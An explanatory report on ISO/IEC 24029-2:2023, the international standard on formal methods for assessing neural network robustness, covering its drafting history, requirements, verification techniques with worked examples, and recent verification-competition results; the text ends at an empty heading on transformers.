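# ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, the international standard on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks

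## What is ISO/IEC 24029-2, and how did it come about?

ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 is an international standard on using mathematical proof to assess whether a neural network keeps behaving as intended when its inputs change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in August 2023 as the second part of a series on the robustness of neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, such as naming the object in a photograph, rather than following rules written by a programmer. A very small difference in an input can change the network's answer, and its developers may miss this in testing.

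In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, which the British Standards Institution put online for comment, the people who proposed the standard explained why robustness is hard to assess. Networks have "adversarial examples", inputs with small and very specific changes that make the network behave quite differently. Good performance on some inputs is also a poor guide to performance on others, so experiments leave a lot of doubt. Testing every input would remove that doubt, but there are too many inputs, or their range is too open to define. A colour pixel with 8 bits per channel can take 256³ values, about 16.8 million, so even for images of only 40 by 40 pixels there are 256 to the power of 4,800 possibilities, a number with more than 11,500 digits.

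### Showing robustness and proving it

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) defines robustness as the ability of a system to keep its level of performance "under varying conditions". The proposers had written "under any conditions", which no real system could satisfy. A change to an input is called a perturbation, and it can come from noise, the environment or an attacker. One of the standard's examples is a medical scanner, which never produces the same image of a patient twice, because the patient shifts a little, the light in the room changes or the image processing adds noise. Another is a self-driving car, whose cameras have to cope with changing weather, pollution and light.

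In its introduction, ISO/IEC 24029-2 distinguishes demonstrating robustness, for which statistics can be enough, from proving it, which requires some formal analysis. Suppose a developer runs a network on 10,000 randomly altered images and finds no errors. The developer can then use ordinary statistics to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on images altered in the same random way is below about 3 in 10,000. That is good enough for many purposes, but the network may still fail on some images, and an attacker will search for those rather than pick images at random. A proof covers every input in a set that the developer has described beforehand.

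Formal methods are the mathematical techniques that can deliver such proofs. Engineers have long used them on conventional software, where they specify precisely what a system has to do and then verify that it does. Their use on neural networks is fairly recent, and the standard's introduction contains an example of how the idea carries over. A network takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as car or airplane. Mathematically the network is a function: pixel intensities go in, a probability for each label comes out, and the label with the highest probability is the answer. Now take one image that the network labels "car", and ask whether changing the value of any single pixel would change the label. Written out, the claim that it would not is:

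*for every pixel i and every value v, label(x with pixel i set to v) = "car"*

where x is the original image. For a given network and a given image this is either true or false.

For a picture of 40 by 40 pixels, an engineer could check the claim by brute force, since it concerns about 27 billion altered images. If two pixels may change at once, the number rises to about 360 billion billion, which is too many to check. A formal method avoids checking each image by reasoning about the function itself. ISO/IEC describe the work in three steps: build a model that captures every possible behaviour of the system, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a method such as a solver, abstract interpretation or model checking. The result is a proof, a counterexample (here, an altered picture of the car that the network labels as something else), or no conclusion, which may surprise people used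 to software tests that either pass or fail.

### What kind of document it is

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, which nominate experts and vote on drafts. Under the two organisations' drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021), following a standard is voluntary, although a law or a contract can make it obligatory by referring to it. A standard sets out what somebody has to do to claim conformance with it, and the rules reserve particular verbs for this. "Shall" marks a requirement, which allows no deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility or a capability. Writers keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature.

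A change of verb between the draft and the published standard turned what had read like advice into a requirement. In the draft, ISO/IEC (2022), a domain, meaning the set of possible inputs to a network, "needs to be determined" by clearly defined attributes if it is to be of practical use. "Needs to" is not among the verbs that the drafting rules recognise, and the published text uses "shall" instead. In both versions, the experts only recommended that training data be representative of the data the network will receive in use. A developer can therefore still claim conformance on that point after training on unrepresentative data, but must define the domain to conform with the requirement.

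Part 1 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a Technical Report that provides background on existing methods. The drafting rules do not allow a Technical Report to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so nobody can conform to Part 1. Its table of contents, which is public in the European edition, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), has a chapter each on statistical methods, formal methods, and empirical methods such as field trials and benchmarking. The chapter on formal methods is about three pages long, and Part 2 expands the subject into a 23-page standard that contains requirements.

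### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC develop their AI standards in Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of JTC 1, their joint technical committee on information technology. The 24029 series belongs to SC 42's Working Group 3, which deals with trustworthiness, according to a Luxembourg government overview, Portail Qualité's *Technical Standardization Data Sheet Trustworthy AI* (2025).

The case for a second part was that Part 1 described ways to measure robustness, while engineers had no guidance on how to use such measures in a proof. According to the proposers, whose text is in BSI's notice, an engineer has to answer three questions:

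- Which property should the system have, and how can one translate it into terms that a formal method can prove?
- How can one express, at a higher level, the properties that the method has checked?
- Which formal method suits the kind of property in question?

Two of these are about translating into mathematics and back. That emphasis seems right, because a formal method can prove a statement that has little to do with what the engineer wanted to know.

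The proposal probably dates from early 2020, judging by the project's due date for publication, which was 11 June 2023 according to the ISO/IEC catalogue record. The longest of the three timetables in the joint committee's rules, ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), allows 36 months from the approval of a project, and national bodies normally have 12 weeks before that to vote on the proposal. For approval, the rules require two thirds of the participating members who vote to be in favour. In a committee of more than 16 participating members, at least five of them must also nominate experts and commit to taking part.

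Experts then write working drafts and committee drafts until the text is ready for a vote of all national bodies. For Part 2 that vote ran from 12 July to 4 October 2022. According to ISO's guide to voting, a draft passes at this stage if two thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The draft evidently passed, because by late January 2023 ISO/IEC had registered a final version for formal approval. The standard came out about seven weeks late, on 1 August 2023 according to IEC's web store.

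The text changed a fair amount between the 2022 vote and publication. The list of definitions grew from 10 to 18. The draft's foreword credits only SC 42, while the published one adds CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The two committees worked together under the Vienna Agreement on technical cooperation between ISO and CEN. The European side's own interest in the text relates to European law.

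Some changes made the text worse. The draft defines "model" as "formal expression of a theory", but the published standard uses those words to define "model checking", which is a verification technique. A note on sensitivity, one of the four robustness properties in the standard, is also backwards. Sensitivity is the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, yet according to the note, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the change in the input is informative. Both look like editing slips that a specialist would easily spot but that would confuse other readers.

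### The editor and his company

Arnault Ioualalen, chief executive of the French company Numalis, is the editor of the whole series. He has a doctorate in computer science and co-founded the company in 2015, according to SIDO's conference biography, *Arnault Ioualalen*. By February 2020 he was speaking publicly, as an SC 42 expert, about validating the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, according to Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen’s intervention at AFNET on standardization* (2020). Numalis stands to gain if customers adopt the standard, because it sells Saimple, a program for analysing and documenting the robustness and explainability of AI systems, and advertises it as a way to comply with standards, particularly those that set robustness requirements.

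An editor has rather little formal authority to make decisions. JTC 1 has no project leaders. A convenor leads each working group, and each project has an editor, whom the proposer should nominate. Under the current procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026), the editor updates the text, makes sure it follows the drafting rules and carries out the group's editing instructions. The editor must also act "in a purely international capacity", which means setting aside any national position. This rule does not cover commercial interests.

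Working groups decide a standard's content by consensus, and the national bodies vote on the result. Most of the experts in these groups sit as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. An editor has no authority to insert a requirement that the group has rejected, but still has some influence, because the person drafting the text tends to suggest the wording. Numalis describes Ioualalen's role as helping to reach international consensus on the documents. The public part of the text mentions no product, and the table of contents covers several competing families of techniques.

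Numalis is less reliable on the dates. On its standardisation page, the company puts the publication of Part 1 in 2019 and Part 2 in 2021, but ISO's dates are March 2021 and August 2023. Numalis' own announcement of Part 1, *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* (2021), went out on 15 March 2021, five days after the publication date listed in IEC's web store.

### How much of the text is public

ISO/IEC sell the standard for 135 Swiss francs. A free sample contains the table of contents, the foreword, the introduction, the scope, all 18 definitions and the first part of clause 5, on assessing robustness. It ends on page 6, in the opening paragraphs on sensitivity. Only the headings of the remaining pages are public. Those pages include the rest of clause 5, all of clause 6, on the types of network and method to which the standard applies, and all of clause 7, on robustness during a system's life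 cycle. The free sample of the 2022 draft stops slightly earlier.

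## What does the standard require?

ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers how to carry out an assessment. Its requirements set out what an engineer must define and write down before proving anything about a network. Clause 5, roughly half of which is public, deals with the properties an engineer might want to prove.

### Three steps and three results

The first of the standard's three steps, modelling the system, is easier for a trained network than for most software, because the engineer can read out every number in it. But the model usually treats those numbers as exact, whereas a chip rounds them. If the network steers a car, the model may also have to include the road.

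It is hard to state a requirement for conditions such as fog, which nobody can define with a formula. ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 suggests in 5.1 verifying a network with "relevant proxy specifications", meaning stand-ins that can be written down. A developer might represent fog as a loss of contrast of up to 30%. The proof then covers every loss of contrast in that range, but how far it applies to real fog depends on how well loss of contrast represents fog, which no formal method can check.

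Applying a formal method then yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. After a proof, the engineer can stop testing for that property, but only within the region of inputs that the requirement described. A counterexample is a specific input that breaks the requirement. The engineer can run it through the network to confirm the failure, then retrain the network or add a safeguard. The engineer can also shrink the region until the proof succeeds. This is legitimate, but a customer who is told only that the property was "proved" will not know that the new proof covers fewer inputs.

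An inconclusive result typically means the method ran out of time or used too rough an approximation, so the network may still be robust. The public text contains no instruction for this case. An engineer can split the region into smaller pieces, try a slower and more precise method, or use statistical methods instead.

### The domain

Every property in the public part of clause 5 concerns some set of inputs, so the engineer has to start by defining that set, called the domain. Under 5.2 of the published text, clearly defined attributes "shall" determine the domain. Attributes can be numbers, such as a pixel's brightness or a sound's loudness, but also the words in a sentence or the edges in a graph. A developer can generate new inputs from an existing one by varying an attribute. The standard recommends putting limits on the attributes in the robustness specification and describing the domain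 well enough for the system to do its task.

In one example domain, for capturing faces, faces have to be at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically needs more than 70% of the face to be visible. Performance gets worse when the camera is more than 30 degrees above the face or 20 degrees below it. An engineer could turn most of this into mathematics. But the system in the example also copes with partly covered faces "to some extent", which is not a clearly defined attribute.

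A domain can be finite and still be too big to test exhaustively, as with the 40 by 40 pixel images described earlier. Even an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, which gives about 10 to the power 7,398 possible images. A computer that had checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10 to the power 27. If each colour value in a single image may move by just one step up or down, there are still up to 3 to the power 3,072 variants, or about 10 to the power 1,466.

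ISO/IEC define a "bounded domain" as one with finitely many objects, whereas a mathematician would call the numbers between 0 and 1 bounded even though there are infinitely many of them. A "bounded object" is one that a finite number of attributes can represent. The standard explains the requirement on attributes as meaning that the domain contains bounded objects. Any digital image is a bounded object, so the only demanding part of the requirement is that the domain be "clearly defined".

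### Local and global properties

A local property is about the surroundings of one sample input. The example in 5.1 is a picture that the network correctly labels as a car, and the property is that every rotation of it within 5 degrees also gets that label:

*for every angle θ between −5° and 5°: label(x₀ rotated by θ) = "car"*

where x₀ is the original picture. The weakness, which ISO/IEC point out themselves, is that the guarantee does not extend to any other picture. A developer can repeat the proof for 1,000 test pictures and perhaps succeed with 870. But to conclude anything about pictures outside the test set, the developer is back to statistics.

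A proof of robustness applies only to the changes its property describes. Rotating an image by 5 degrees can alter many pixels by a lot, so a proof about small changes to each pixel does not cover it. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that networks can resist small pixel changes and still fail when the image is spatially transformed.

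A global property holds for all possible inputs. The standard's example is a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, whose inputs have physical meanings, such as the distance to the other aircraft. An engineer can set a valid range for each input and then state a rule that covers all of them, such as that the system never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far off and flying away. Global properties are much harder to state for images. Each pixel can take any value from 0 to 255, but most combinations of those values are random noise, for which the network has no right answer to give.

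Researchers do not agree on what global robustness means, as Wang and colleagues found when they compared definitions. The obvious candidate is local robustness around every input at once, but that is impossible for any useful classifier. If a network uses two labels, there is a border between them, and an input right next to the border changes label after a minute change. One way out is to let the network decline to answer near the border. Another is to limit how far the output scores can move:

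*for all inputs x and x′ in D: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε*

Here f is the network, D is the domain, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, for example the largest change in any one pixel. The engineer chooses δ and ε. The public text of the standard contains no such formula, so a developer who reports a "global" proof should state which definition the proof uses.

### Stability

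The table of contents lists four properties under clause 5: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. According to 5.1 of the published text, the list is not exhaustive. The public text defines all four only in words, and the formulas below are this report's own.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 describes two ways to ask about it. The closed form is a yes-or-no question about whether the variation is under a given threshold.

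*for every x in D: |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε*

This suits a network that outputs a number, such as the distance to the car in front. For a classifier, the condition becomes label(x) = label(x₀).

The open form is a search: what is the largest stable domain?

*r\* = the largest r such that label(x) = label(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r*

Identifying the "largest" region requires a measure of size, and the formula uses distance from the original input. When several attributes vary, there may be no single largest region. For example, a network might tolerate 8 degrees of rotation in good light but only 3 degrees in dim light, and someone must decide which of these regions counts as larger.

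Engineers often cannot compute r\* exactly, but they can bound it from both sides. Suppose a proof shows that no change of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel alters the network's answer, and an attack finds a change of 5 levels that does. Then r\* lies between 2 and 5. The attack does not show that all other changes of 5 levels also alter the answer, so Wang and colleagues, who describe this two-sided approach, go too far when they write that every change beyond the upper value does.

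Under 5.3.1, anyone who wants to prove that a network keeps performing on noisy inputs "shall" express a stability property. ISO/IEC recommend stability for domains where the expected behaviour is fairly regular, and advise against it for chaotic systems. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny difference at the start can lead to a completely different outcome, so a good forecasting network should not give the same answer in both cases. ISO/IEC still allow stability as a way to compare networks for chaotic systems.

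The published text also has a subclause on the stability criterion, the rule for deciding whether the property holds. The criterion covers the whole domain, not just a set of examples such as the training data. The criterion "shall" define at least the input values, the output values and the expected property. Developers may use it to compare networks, but for an accurate comparison the task, the domain and the objective that the criterion proves "shall" all be the same. A supplier therefore cannot compare its own proof for rotations of 5 degrees with a rival's failure at 10 degrees.

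A stable network can still be wrong. For example, a network that answers "car" to every picture is perfectly stable. ISO/IEC 24029-2 addresses this by making the criterion rely on information about the expected output, which the developer already has or obtains from a simulation or a solver. This limits where stability is useful, since developers often train networks because they have no other way of getting the answer.

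### Sensitivity, relevance and reachability

On the face of it, sensitivity is just stability upside down, but ISO/IEC give it a different use. A sensitivity analysis measures how much the output varies and which inputs can influence that, and the engineer compares the result with what they already know about the system. In symbols:

*S(D) = the largest |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x and x′ in D*

*Sᵢ(D) = the largest |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x and x′ in D that differ only in input i*

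For example, a network that predicts a car's braking distance from its speed, its colour and the wetness of the road should give an output that varies a lot with speed and not at all with colour. If the output varied a lot with colour, the network would have learned something false, perhaps because the red cars in the training data were mostly sports cars.

Clause 5.4.1 of the published text requires a sensitivity analysis to cover a domain of inputs when its purpose is to determine whether the network's output stays bounded. Measuring a few points is not enough, because the output could rise sharply between them.

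For relevance, only the definition and two headings are public. It is the order of the inputs by how much each affects the output, which one could write as:

*input i ranks above input j if Sᵢ(D) > Sⱼ(D)*

For braking distance, speed should rank first and colour last. This formula ranks inputs by the largest effect each can have anywhere in the domain. Ranking them by average effect could produce a different order, and the definition does not specify which measure to use.

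Reachability is whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in a given environment, and again only the definition and the headings are public. The difference from stability is that the network's output now affects its next input. If E describes how the environment responds to the agent, S is the set of possible starting states and U a set of dangerous ones, then safety for T steps means:

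*sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, f(sₜ)), and for every s₀ in S and every t from 0 to T: sₜ is not in U*

This can catch failures that a stability proof misses. Suppose a steering network moves a car 1 cm too far to the left at every step, with ten steps a second. Each error is well within any sensible threshold, but after a minute the car is 6 metres off course. The table of contents lists separate subclauses for deterministic and non-deterministic environments. In a non-deterministic one, such as a road with gusts of wind, E gives several possible next states, and the agent has to stay safe in all of them.

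### Robustness over the life cycle

Clause 7 covers the stages of a system's life from design to operation. ISO/IEC say in the introduction that the standard gives criteria for each stage, but little about those criteria is public beyond the table of contents.

The headings for design and development are "Identifying the recognized features" and "Checking separability". The first is presumably about which parts of an input the network uses, where relevance would help. The second is probably about whether the network keeps inputs of different classes far enough apart that a small change does not turn one into another.

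The section on verification and validation has subclauses on covering parts of the input domain and on measuring the impact of perturbations. This seems to mean that an engineer divides the domain into pieces, tries to prove the property for each one, and records how much of the domain the proofs cover. Dividing the domain would also make inconclusive results less of a problem, since a method that fails on the whole domain may succeed on most of the pieces.

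ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft of Part 3 gives some evidence of what Part 2 covers on deployment. It refers readers to subclause 7.4 of Part 2 for details of two transformations, a change in the arithmetic of each operator and a reordering of numerical expressions. Developers often make the first change when they train a network with 32-bit numbers and then convert it to 8-bit ones so that it runs on a cheaper chip. Reordering can also change the result, because computers round after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 1. A proof about the network as trained therefore does not automatically hold for the network on the chip.

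The last stage, operation and monitoring, has headings on robustness over a domain of operation and on changes in robustness. Conditions change after a system goes into use, for example when a factory replaces a camera. The inputs may then fall outside the domain that the proof covered, so the proof no longer applies to them.

### What changed between the draft and the published text

Some changes after the 2022 draft improved the standard. The draft used only "needs to" when stating the conditions for comparing networks. Its sentence on sensitivity could be read as requiring everyone to carry out a sensitivity analysis, while the published sentence applies only to those who use the analysis to check that a network stays bounded. The draft gave relevance and reachability their own subclauses but did not define them.

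Three other changes introduced errors or at least confusion. One of them reversed the meaning of the note on sensitivity. The draft had the correct wording, "Sensitivity is responding to change when input change is informative." The published note is almost identical to the note on stability, where the wording is correct, so an editor probably reused that sentence and forgot to change "less" to "more". The definition above the note is still correct, but a buyer who relies on the note could ask for a highly sensitive network and mean one that ignores meaningful changes, while the supplier understands the opposite.

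The published standard mistakenly gives "model checking" the draft's definition of "model" ("formal expression of a theory"). This probably happened because the draft put "model checking" in angle brackets before that definition, to show the field in which "model" has that meaning, and the label was then mistaken for the term being defined. Model checking is a technique that explores the states a system can reach and checks them against a requirement. Under the published definition, a supplier could claim to have done model checking after only writing down some equations. The error matters because the table of contents lists model checking among the methods in clause 6.

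The third change is to a sentence in 5.1 about variations in the environment, such as weather and lighting. In the draft, these are typically not expected to change the network's "output". In the published text, they are not expected to change its "robustness". One possible reason for the change is that a driving system's output should sometimes vary with the weather. But the draft described the property one would want to prove, and the new sentence comes close to assuming it. A careless developer could take it as permission to assess a network in sunshine and assume that the result holds in fog.

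### Could an auditor certify against it?

An auditor could check all five "shall" sentences in the public text, mostly from paperwork. It is easy to see whether the developer has written down a domain, a stability property and a criterion, and whether two networks did the same task on the same domain. The auditor would mainly need judgement to decide whether the attributes are "clearly defined". The later clauses may well contain more requirements, which could be worded more strictly or more vaguely.

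The public parts of the standard set no pass mark. They give no value for the threshold ε, no minimum size for the region and no share of the test images for which a proof has to succeed. As far as the public requirements go, a developer could conform by taking a single picture and proving that changing each pixel by one brightness level does not alter the label. The developer might even conform after finding a counterexample, because the public text requires the stability property to be expressed but does not require the network to have it. The non-public pages could contain a pass mark, but this is unlikely because the standard's scope covers only how to select, apply and manage formal methods.

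Leaving out a number is defensible because the tolerable drop in performance depends on the use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tolerable drop should be smaller for clinical decisions than for low-risk ones. But without a number, a certificate based on the public requirements would show only that a developer had set up the assessment properly. A buyer who wants to know whether the network is robust would still have to ask for the domain, the threshold and the results.

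## How do the methods work, and how large a network can they handle?

How much a developer can prove about a network depends on the method. The standard's table of contents lists solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking under clause 6. The text under these headings is not public, but researchers have described the methods in detail elsewhere.

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplication and addition, and it is easy to work out how much a sum can change when the numbers in it change. The units between these sums are harder to analyze. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative values into zero. When a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, a proof has to cover both cases.

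### A network small enough to check by hand

Two inputs and two ReLUs are enough to show how the methods differ:

*h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)*

*h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)*

*score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5*

A positive score means class A. For the input (1, 0) both units give 1, so the score is 1.5 and the answer is A. Does the answer stay A if each input can change by up to r?

At r = 0.3, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3. Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can fall below 0.4, so the score is at least 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. This proof uses only interval arithmetic, the simplest form of abstract interpretation. The bound is rather crude, because x₂ would have to be −0.3 and 0.3 at the same time for both units to drop to 0.4. The true minimum is 0.9.

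At r = 0.6 the crudeness matters. Both sums can now fall to −0.2, which the ReLUs turn into 0, so the interval bound on the score is −0.5 and the result is inconclusive. An exact method looks separately at each combination of active units, meaning units with a positive input:

- If both are active, the score is 2x₁ − 0.5. Since x₁ is at least 0.4, this is at least 0.3.
- If only the first is active, x₂ is at least as large as x₁, and the score, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, is again at least 0.3.
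- If only the second is active, the same holds by symmetry.
- Both can be inactive only if x₁ is zero or less, which cannot happen here.

So the answer is A everywhere in the region. At r = 0.8 the region includes the input (0.2, 0), which is a counterexample because it scores −0.1. For any r up to 1 the lowest score is 1.5 − 2r, so the class is stable for every r below 0.75. Interval bounds prove this only for r below 0.375, half the true limit.

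### Solvers

Each ReLU whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases. Two such units can produce 4 cases, 10 can produce 1,024, and 100 about 10³⁰. Each case is easy to check, because the network is linear once every ReLU's state is fixed. At r = 0.3 both signs were certain and there was only one case, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the region as well as the size of the network.

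Solvers are designed to avoid checking every case. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for an input that breaks the property. It assumes a state, active or inactive, for one ReLU at a time, uses arithmetic to check whether the assumptions so far are compatible, and backtracks when they are not. A single contradiction can rule out a huge number of cases.

A mixed-integer programming solver treats the problem as one of minimising the score. It represents the state of each undecided ReLU by a variable a, which is 1 for active and 0 for inactive. For the first unit at r = 0.6, whose input z = x₁ + x₂ lies between −0.2 and 2.2, the constraints are:

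*h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≤ z + 0.2(1 − a), h₁ ≤ 2.2a*

Setting a = 1 forces h₁ to equal z, and setting a = 0 forces h₁ to be 0. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives an answer no higher than the true one. Here the answer is 0.3, which is enough to complete the proof without trying a = 0 and a = 1 separately. On harder problems, the solver has to fix some of the variables at 0 or 1 and repeat the calculation.

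In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) call methods like these complete, meaning that they produce either a proof or a counterexample unless they reach the time limit. Their worst-case running time is still exponential, and it is hard to predict which problems will come close to it.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible output. If the whole region satisfies the property, so does the network. If part of the region violates the property, the network may still satisfy it, because that part may contain no real output. The method alone can therefore prove robustness but cannot disprove it.

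Better versions than intervals keep track of how each value depends on the inputs. One approach puts a straight line under the ReLU, using the fact that ReLU(z) is at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 1 for both units, the example gives:

*score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 0.5*

The x₂ terms cancel, and at r = 0.6 the bound is 0.3 without any splitting. With α = 0 the bound is −0.5, no better than intervals. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes two ways of choosing the slope. One is a simple rule that sets the slope to 1 when the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise. The other uses an optimiser to adjust all the slopes until the proof succeeds.

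The time needed to compute such bounds typically grows only polynomially with the size of the network, whereas exact bounds often take exponential time. The strongest current tools combine the two ideas by computing bounds first, splitting on a ReLU only if the bounds are too loose, and then computing bounds again for each half.

### Reachability analysis and model checking

Reachability analysis applies the same kind of calculation to a network that acts repeatedly on its surroundings. Suppose a car starts within 1 metre of the middle of its lane, and its steering network halves that distance at every step. In a deterministic environment, the car is within 0.5 metres after one step and 0.25 metres after two. If wind can also push the car by up to 0.1 metres either way at each step, the environment is non-deterministic. The limits for the first three steps become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 metres,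 and later limits approach 0.2. Because the car is still inside its starting range after one step, the same reasoning applies to every later step, and the car is never more than 1 metre from the middle.

Proofs for real systems often cover only a fixed number of steps. A real network does not halve the distance exactly, so the tool has to overestimate the set of possible positions, and each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. After enough steps, the set may include a crash that could never happen, which makes the analysis inconclusive.

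Model checking suits rules about sequences of states, such as "after a warning, the car always slows down before it changes lane". If the rule fails, the engineer gets the sequence of states that breaks it. The method works best with a finite number of states. A network with continuous inputs has infinitely many, so the engineer must first group them into cells without leaving out any real behaviour. Five inputs with 100 cells each give 10 billion combinations, and the method usually fails by running out of memory.

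### What the tools can prove

In the published text, ISO/IEC accept that scalability can be an issue for formal methods but maintain that the methods apply to all types of neural network. The best public test of this is an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026, each on one rented machine, usually with a single graphics processor (GPU). The main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in each benchmark were supposed to total no more than six hours.

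The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of all cases came from one set of tiny sentence classifiers. Without that set the share is 91%, which is still high. The results vary a lot between benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per case | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
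| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
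| Photographs, 1,000 classes (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every case for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. One reason is that some of the VGG16 cases allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. Another is that the transformer benchmark excludes cases that a quick attack or simple bounds could settle, so the 62% is a success rate on hard cases.

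A test without such a filter gives a better idea of ordinary performance. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, and 14% for the worst network. But Kaulen had trained these networks to make proofs easier, and their accuracy was modest: the best classified 85% of small photographs correctly. Another got 84% right, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% as both correct and robust to a change of 2 brightness levels out of 255. When the permitted change was 8 levels, the corresponding network got 57% right, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35%. A developer who wants proofs for images may have to accept a less accurate network, which seems to me a bigger practical obstacle than the time limit.

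The claim about all types of network holds up in that tools exist for most of them. The competition included convolutional networks, transformers and binarised networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1. But a tool may accept a network without being able to prove anything about it. Only three tools solved any of the problems on the binarised traffic-sign networks, and all their results were counterexamples rather than proofs of robustness.

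The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while no other tool managed more than 123. The benchmark cannot be used to confirm whether this is a real advance, because its proposers had excluded nearly all the cases with known counterexamples. A tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time would probably not have been penalised. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

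Rounding can also make a counterexample very close to the boundary appear in one software version and not in another. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they rely on GPUs for large networks.

It is difficult to say how fast the field is improving, because the competition totals for 2025 and 2026 are not comparable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks, while the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks. Tools have at least become easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude write a verifier, Vibecheck, over two months, and it came second with 3,108 cases solved and no penalties.

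### Two aerospace studies

Airbus used to check stability by sampling inputs at random around a test point, which was slow and covered only part of the region. In a 2024 study, Ducoffe and colleagues tried formal methods on prototype networks that predict the stress on aircraft parts to help plan maintenance. Each network had 216 loads as inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs, and 81 stresses as outputs. The study tested whether each stress would stay within 5% if every load varied by up to 5%, with a fixed tolerance for small stresses.

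The engineers ran the faster methods first. For one network, attacks found counterexamples at 448 of the 1,000 test points. Linear bounds then proved stability at 529 of the remaining 552, and a mixed-integer solver proved it at the last 23. Those 23 points took 96% of the running time, but the whole sequence still took less than a third of the time the solver needed on its own.

In the worst case, a solver would have to check about 10^99 combinations for 330 ReLUs, but this one reached an answer for every point. The exponential worst case is therefore no reason to rule out exact methods for a network of this size. The more worrying result for Airbus was that the network was unstable at 45% of the points, although the networks tested were research prototypes, less mature than the models Airbus was developing for use.

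*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani et al., 2025) examines much smaller networks, in a program that detects faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn it. The program contains two networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs. The SMT solver Marabou always returned a conclusive result at that size, and the obstacle was the software around the networks.

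But the networks do not receive the sensor readings directly. An earlier stage estimates friction from the readings, detects sudden changes and summarises them in histograms. Its designers had not planned for verification, and Longuet and colleagues could not verify the program as a whole. They could prove that a network tolerates certain changes to a histogram, but could not formally determine which histograms would result from, for example, a drifting sensor or missing data. A company that wants a proof for a complete system would benefit from considering verification before designing the system.

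### Transformers and language models

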